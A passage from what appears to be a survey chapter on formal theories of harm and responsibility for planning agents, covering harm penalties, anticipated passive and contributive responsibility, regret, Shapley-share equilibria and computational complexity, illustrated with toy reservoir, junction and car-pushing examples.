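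Better knowledge wouldn't solve the problem of the farm's gate, though. The fish will die in season (b), but the farm may have a right to its water, and its owner may know something about the fish or the crops that the agent doesn't. A duty to prevent all harm would also be endless, since a capable agent could always reduce some harm by taking control of more things. These objections are weaker when the threat comes from a natural process such as evaporation, which involves no one's rights or plans.

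On the other hand, it seems wrong for an agent to let a serious harm happen when it could easily prevent it. Richens and colleagues accept that a bystander who withholds treatment may deserve moral condemnation, even though the harm is 0 by their measure. A measure of harm done is therefore not a complete guide to conduct. Some agents also have the job of preventing harm. If the agent's owner employs it to look after the reservoir, the natural default is that it covers the water, so failing to cover it counts as harm.

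The objective U − λh is a compromise between these views. It gives weight 1 to a benefit, including the prevention of a harm, and weight 1 + λ to a harm that the agent does. Suppose, for illustration, that we can add up losses to different parties. Using the cover causes the owner a loss of 5 and saves fish worth 100, so the agent uses it unless λ is above 19. Closing the gate in season (b) saves the same fish but causes the farm a loss of, say, 60, so the agent closes it only if λ is below 2/3.

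A weight of this kind never rules out any action. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. If all six lives count equally, an agent with this objective spares Billy only when λ is at least 4, and with more patients λ would have to be higher. Beckers and colleagues instead minimise harm, taking everyone's current state of health as the default. They conclude that killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody.

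That conclusion depends on what we take the patients' default to be. If their default is staying alive, they end up below it when the hospital spares Billy, and they would have lived if the hospital had killed him. Both conditions for harm are then met for each of the five patients. To get the intended answer, we have to assume that the patients' default is for their illnesses to run their course. The definition doesn't explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it, because the choice of default already determines the answer.

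It may be better to make that choice openly, by specifying which harms the agent must prevent and what means it may use. At the reservoir, the agent might have permission to cover the water and warn the farm, but not to touch the farm's gate. It would then save the fish in season (c). In season (b) it would draw less water and warn the farm, but it would let the fish die if the farm ignored the warning.

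## Choosing plans that avoid responsibility for harm

The agent at the reservoir has to choose how much water to draw before it knows how much the farm will take. With a penalty on harm, its score depends on the outcome. A designer could instead have the agent check each plan in advance and reject any that might make it responsible for the fish's deaths. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) develop this idea in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* for agents that act in the same world and can't communicate.

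### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Their main example has two cars at a junction. In each of two time steps, a car can move or wait. If both move in the same step and neither has crossed yet, they collide. A plan lists what an agent will do at each step, and it can make the agent responsible for an outcome in three ways:

- Active responsibility: the agent's plan guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
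- Passive responsibility: the outcome happened, and the agent could have prevented it with a different plan while everyone else kept to theirs.
- Contributive responsibility: the agent belonged to a group whose plans guaranteed the outcome, and the plans of the group's other members did not.

In all three cases, an agent can be responsible for an outcome only if it was avoidable, meaning that some combination of plans for all the agents would have prevented it.

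Passive responsibility is the but-for test applied to whole plans, and contributive responsibility resembles the NESS test. Parker and colleagues introduce contributive responsibility because of a case just like that of Able, Baker and Charlie.

| Outcome | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars move at once and collide | Neither | Both | Both |
| Both cars wait throughout, so car 1 never crosses | Car 1 | Car 1 | Car 1 |
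| Three men push a car off a cliff, two being enough | Nobody | Nobody | All three |

Contributive responsibility differs from Wright's reading of NESS in cases of preemption, such as when a fire reaches a house that another fire has already destroyed. If an arsonist lit the later fire, his plan guaranteed that the house would be gone by evening, so he is even actively responsible for that outcome. A court deciding who destroyed the house should not accept that conclusion. The difference matters much less when someone is choosing a plan, because the arsonist couldn't have known that another fire would reach the house first.

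Parker and colleagues prove that every avoidable outcome that happens has at least one contributively responsible agent. The agents' plans together determine everything that happens, so they guarantee the outcome. Because the outcome was avoidable, it is not guaranteed when no agent's plan is fixed. If we remove the plans one at a time, the outcome must stop being guaranteed at some point, and the agent whose plan we removed at that point is contributively responsible.

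The theorem doesn't always identify someone who could be blamed. Suppose evaporation alone kills the fish. If we treat evaporation as part of the fixed background, the deaths were unavoidable and nobody is responsible. If we model it as another agent, the deaths were avoidable, but evaporation is the only agent responsible for them.

### Judging a plan before anyone acts

A plan carries anticipated responsibility if, from some starting state that the agent considers possible, the others could act in a way that would leave the agent responsible for harm. This changes the verdict on Able's push.

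| What Baker and Charlie do | If Able pushes | If Able stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Both push | The car falls, and he couldn't have prevented it | The car falls, and he couldn't have prevented it |
| One pushes | The car falls, and he could have prevented it | The car is safe |
| Neither pushes | The car is safe | The car is safe |

After Able, Baker and Charlie have all pushed, Able is not passively responsible. But before anyone pushes, he can foresee a case in which his push would be decisive, so pushing carries anticipated passive responsibility, while staying back does not. The same is true for Baker and Charlie, so if all three avoid anticipated passive responsibility, nobody pushes.

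Parker and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If every agent follows a plan with no anticipated passive responsibility for a harm, and the harm is avoidable, then it doesn't happen. The agents don't need to communicate, and no single agent needs the power to prevent the harm alone. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an avoidable harm happens anyway. By the earlier theorem, someone is contributively responsible. Say it is Able, because his plan and Baker's together guaranteed the harm and Baker's alone did not.
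2. Since Baker's plan alone did not guarantee the harm, there are plans for Able and Charlie under which it doesn't happen. For example, both of them stay back.
3. Now give Able his actual plan again, and leave Charlie's as it is in step 2. Able and Baker are both acting as they really did, which guarantees the harm. But Able could have prevented it by staying back.
4. Able would therefore have been passively responsible in a possible course of events. His plan carried anticipated passive responsibility after all, which contradicts the assumption.

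Under this rule, being sure that the others will push does not excuse pushing. The rule also resolves the case of the two neighbours with bonfires. Either fire, if neglected, could be the only one that spreads, and tending a fire can never burn the house down, so both neighbours tend their fires and there is no loss for a court to divide. The rule also covers failures to help. If an accident needs three helpers and four bystanders are present, all four should help, since any one of them might be the third helper needed.

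Avoiding anticipated *active* responsibility is much less useful. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent can always avoid it, and suggest that engineers could verify that an artificial agent does. But no single push guarantees that the car will fall, so all three men could pass this check and still wreck the car.

A drawback of the rule against anticipated passive responsibility is that it can require an agent to interfere with others when no harm would have occurred. According to another of their theorems, if an agent has a plan that guarantees an avoidable harm won't happen, only plans with that guarantee are free of anticipated passive responsibility for it. Suppose the farm may draw up to 25 units and another 25 may evaporate. The fish can survive a loss of at most 40, so only closing the farm's gate is certain to save them. To avoid anticipated passive responsibility for their deaths,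 the agent must therefore close the gate even in seasons when the fish would have lived anyway.

### Two drivers with no rule of the road

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about which side to use. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. If one driver keeps left, the other might keep right, and the first could then have prevented the crash by keeping right as well. The same applies to keeping right, so both choices carry anticipated passive responsibility, and trying to avoid that responsibility doesn't favour either side. The theorem is still true, but its condition can't be met in this case.

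De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, consider strategies instead of fixed plans. A strategy is a rule for acting in response to what has happened so far. They show that a strategy carries no anticipated passive responsibility for a harm if and only if it is *dominant*, meaning that, whatever the others do, it avoids the harm if any available alternative would. Staying back is dominant for Able if all three men act at the same moment, but neither side of the road is dominant for a driver.

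As a fallback, De Giacomo and colleagues propose *inexcusable* passive responsibility. An agent bears this responsibility if an alternative strategy would have prevented the harm and done at least as well as its actual strategy in every other possible case. In their example, a robot should make sure a plant gets water exactly once in a day, but it may rain. If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it then rains, never watering would have prevented the harm. The robot still has an excuse, because never watering would have failed on a dry day. Watering the plant twice is inexcusable because it fails in any weather.

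An agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility by choosing a strategy that no alternative beats in this sense. If a dominant strategy exists, this method finds it, so De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable passive responsibility the most useful kind for planning. But when no dominant strategy exists, the method does not guarantee safety. For example, two drivers can crash because one keeps left and the other keeps right, and each still has an excuse.

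### Possible and likely

Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more intuitive to hold agents responsible only for reasonably likely outcomes, rather than all possible ones. Their model contains no probabilities, so it can't distinguish between the two. It also assumes that every agent knows what every act would do, so it can't represent a doctor who has never heard that a drug is dangerous.

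The two cars at the junction show how cautious the rule can be. Car 1 doesn't know whether car 2 has already crossed. Car 2 might still be there and might move in the same step as car 1, whichever step that is. Every plan that includes a move therefore carries anticipated passive responsibility for a collision, and car 1 can avoid it only by never crossing, even if car 2 has almost certainly gone.

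Tighter limits on what others can do would help. Suppose at most 10 units can evaporate from the reservoir, and the agent and the farm each have a pump that can draw 20. The agent can safely draw 40 − 10 − 20 = 10 units. If the farm follows the same rule, at least 10 units they could have used stay in the reservoir. If each pump could draw only 15 units, both could safely draw the full 15. A traffic law would help the two drivers in the same way, but only if nobody could break it.

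The problem gets worse if Baker and Charlie can see what Able does before they act. They might, however absurdly, push only if he stays back. The car would then fall because he stayed back, when pushing would have kept it safe. Staying back therefore also carries anticipated passive responsibility. Pushing doesn't even count as inexcusable, because Able can cite the others' possible reaction as his excuse.

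Reactions also complicate judgments after the event, because observers see what Baker did but not what he would have done if Able had stayed back. De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible if at least one strategy consistent with the others' observed behaviour would make it responsible. This seems too harsh on Able if Baker would have pushed anyway. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, 2025) start from a structural causal model, which specifies how the others would have responded, and prove a link between a group causing an outcome and being able to prevent it.

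One remedy is to use probabilities. In *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold* (2025), a group can be responsible for making a bad outcome too probable, whether or not it happens. Such a threshold would help the drivers choose a side. If 99% of drivers keep right, keeping right carries a 1% risk of a crash and keeping left a 99% risk.

But using probabilities also lets Able use his old excuse again. Suppose he may push as long as this adds less than 5% to the chance that the car falls. If he is 97.5% sure that each of the others will push, his push adds only 2 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 4.9%. If all three men are this sure of one another, all three may push. A threshold for the whole group would rule this out, since together they raise the chance of a fall from 0 to 1, but each man would still need a rule for his own part. Relying on what is possible makes agents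 too cautious, but it also prevents them from using one another's expected misconduct as an excuse.

### Several values at once

An agent usually has to consider more than one outcome. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, describe a robot called Anna that cleans a shopping centre. Its tasks include watering the plants and emptying the bins, and a customer called Ben can help or get in the way. The designer sorts the robot's values into levels of priority. One outcome is better than another if it satisfies more values at the highest level, and lower levels only break ties.

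Responsibility for several failures depends on which of them the agent could have avoided together. Suppose Anna could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both, and did neither. If we judge each failure separately, Anna is responsible for both, although she could not have avoided both. Parker and colleagues therefore compare the actual outcome with one alternative at a time. They also count what would have been lost under that alternative, so a robot that emptied the bins instead of watering the plants gets credit for emptying the bins.

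They then accept an agent's excuse for not choosing an alternative if the agent's actual strategy would have done better than the alternative had the others behaved in some different way. They don't also require that it could have done better by at least as much as it actually did worse. The table, which gives the number of tasks that Anna completes, shows why.

| | Ben's first strategy | Ben's second strategy | Ben's third strategy |
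|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's strategy A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anna's strategy B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Anna's strategy C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

B can lose to A by three tasks but can beat it by only two, so under the stricter standard Anna should have preferred A to B. By the same reasoning, she should have preferred B to C and C to A. These preferences form a circle, like the one Sawant and Stensrud found when comparing three medical treatments.

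The main results link responsibility to two standard ideas in decision theory, *regret* and *weak dominance*. Regret is the gap between what an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved given what the others did. An agent that minimises the worst passive responsibility it could incur also minimises its worst possible regret. An agent avoids inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not weakly dominated, meaning that no alternative is always at least as good and sometimes better. Parker and colleagues prove that there is always a strategy that meets both standards, and recommend that agents choose one.

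This gives an agent a goal when every choice carries some responsibility. It doesn't help the two drivers, whose worst regret is a crash whichever side they pick, but it can help at the reservoir, where the farm's water can now count as a value too. Suppose the agent draws 15 units, the farm draws 25 if its gate is open, and we treat the weather as another agent.

| | Hot season, 25 units evaporate | Cool season, nothing evaporates |
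|---|---|---|
| Gate open | The fish die, the farm gets its water | The fish live, the farm gets its water |
| Gate closed | The fish live, the farm gets no water | The fish live, the farm gets no water |

If the two values have equal priority, leaving the gate open is as good as closing it if the season is hot, and better if it is cool. The agent therefore leaves it open and has nothing to regret. If the fish have higher priority, the agent closes the gate, because its worst possible regret is then having needlessly left the farm without water, which is less serious than having let the fish die when it could have saved them. It closes the gate even if a hot season comes only once in a thousand years, because worst-case regret does not depend on how likely each season is.

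Parker and colleagues recognise this weakness. A strategy with a slightly higher worst regret might do much better overall, but they can't define "overall" without probabilities. For some applications they would require only that agents avoid inexcusable responsibility. In the reservoir example, with the fish ranked first, the agent could then either close the gate or leave it open.

### Trading responsibility against reward

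Agents may also accept some responsibility if they gain enough from it. Mu, Najib and Oren (2024), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extended active and passive responsibility to settings with chance. In their later work, Mu and Najib use Shapley shares of the avoidable risk instead, and give each agent the objective

expected reward − λ × share of responsibility

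where λ sets how much the agent cares about responsibility. They then look for an equilibrium between the agents' strategies.

The paper returns to the two cars at the icy junction, where braking fails 20% of the time for car 1 and 60% for car 2. Car 1 earns 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, while car 2 earns 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. In a crash, car 1 loses 3 and car 2 loses 1. With λ at 10, the published equilibrium has car 1 braking with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. This equilibrium must be a mistake, because the formulas behind it set both cars' responsibility to 0 when neither brakes, while the paper elsewhere gives responsibilities of 0.64 and 0.24 for that case. The table shows each car's total score using the paper's own definition of responsibility.

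| | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 brakes | Car 1: 2.64, car 2: 0.88 | Car 1: 2.40, car 2: 2.00 |
| Car 1 doesn't brake | Car 1: −4.60, car 2: 0.40 | Car 1: −7.40, car 2: −0.40 |

Car 1 does better by braking, whatever car 2 does. Given that, car 2 does better by not braking, so in equilibrium car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does. The cars would behave the same way with λ at 0, so the penalty has no effect.

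The penalty on car 2 is weak because car 1 brakes. Car 2's failure to brake then adds only 0.08 to the risk of a crash, and λ would have to exceed 24 before car 2 braked too. If car 1 never braked, car 2 would brake once λ exceeded about 6.7. One agent's care can therefore reduce the penalty for another's carelessness. If each car chose the action that kept the risk lowest, both would brake.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose each of the three men gains 1 by pushing the car, and λ is 2.5. If all three push, each has a third of the responsibility and scores 1 − 2.5/3, or about 0.17. Anyone who stopped would score 0, so nobody stops and the car is lost. If only Able pushes, he scores 1 and the car is safe. Baker or Charlie would score 1 − 2.5/2 = −0.25 by joining him, so both stay back. Both situations are equilibria, and the calculation doesn't show which one the men will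 reach. By contrast, if all three refused any plan with anticipated passive responsibility, the car would be safe.

### How hard the calculations are

An agent can use these methods only if it can do the calculations in time. Parker and colleagues describe how ordinary planning software could check a plan for anticipated passive responsibility. The software would simulate two copies of the world side by side, with the other agents doing the same things in both. The agent follows its plan in the first copy and does something else in the second. The software would search for a case in which the harm happens in the first copy but not in the second. Parker and colleagues leave a full implementation to future work.

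Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the description. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A problem in PSPACE needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponentially long. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can take doubly exponential time, or roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps for a description of size n. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 quintillion when n is 6.

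| Method | Task | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and colleagues (2023) | Check passive responsibility, before or after the event | NP-complete |
| Parker and colleagues (2023) | Check contributive responsibility before the event | NP-complete |
| Parker and colleagues (2023) | Check contributive responsibility after the event | Possibly harder than NP |
| De Giacomo and colleagues | Check a strategy for anticipated passive responsibility | PSPACE-complete in the description of the harm, 2EXPTIME-complete in that of the environment |
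| De Giacomo and colleagues | Check a strategy for anticipated inexcusable responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete in both descriptions |
| De Giacomo and colleagues | Find a strategy that avoids either kind | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Parker and colleagues (2024) | Minimise responsibility for several values | Not yet known |
| Mu and Najib | Calculate a share of responsibility or find an equilibrium | In PSPACE |

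Contributive responsibility may be easier to foresee than to establish afterwards. Establishing it requires searching for a group that the agent completed, and the number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent. Foreseeing it requires no such search, because a plan carries anticipated contributive responsibility exactly when it carries anticipated passive responsibility.

The methods can't be ranked by their complexity classes alone, because each method starts from a different kind of description. Baier, Funke and Majumdar's method for dividing responsibility after the event is in NP, but it needs a full game tree, which can be exponentially larger than the description that Parker and colleagues use. The results also concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier. In the work of De Giacomo and colleagues, the time needed to check a strategy grows only moderately with the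 size of the strategy, but doubly exponentially with the size of the descriptions of the harm and of everything the other agents and nature might do.
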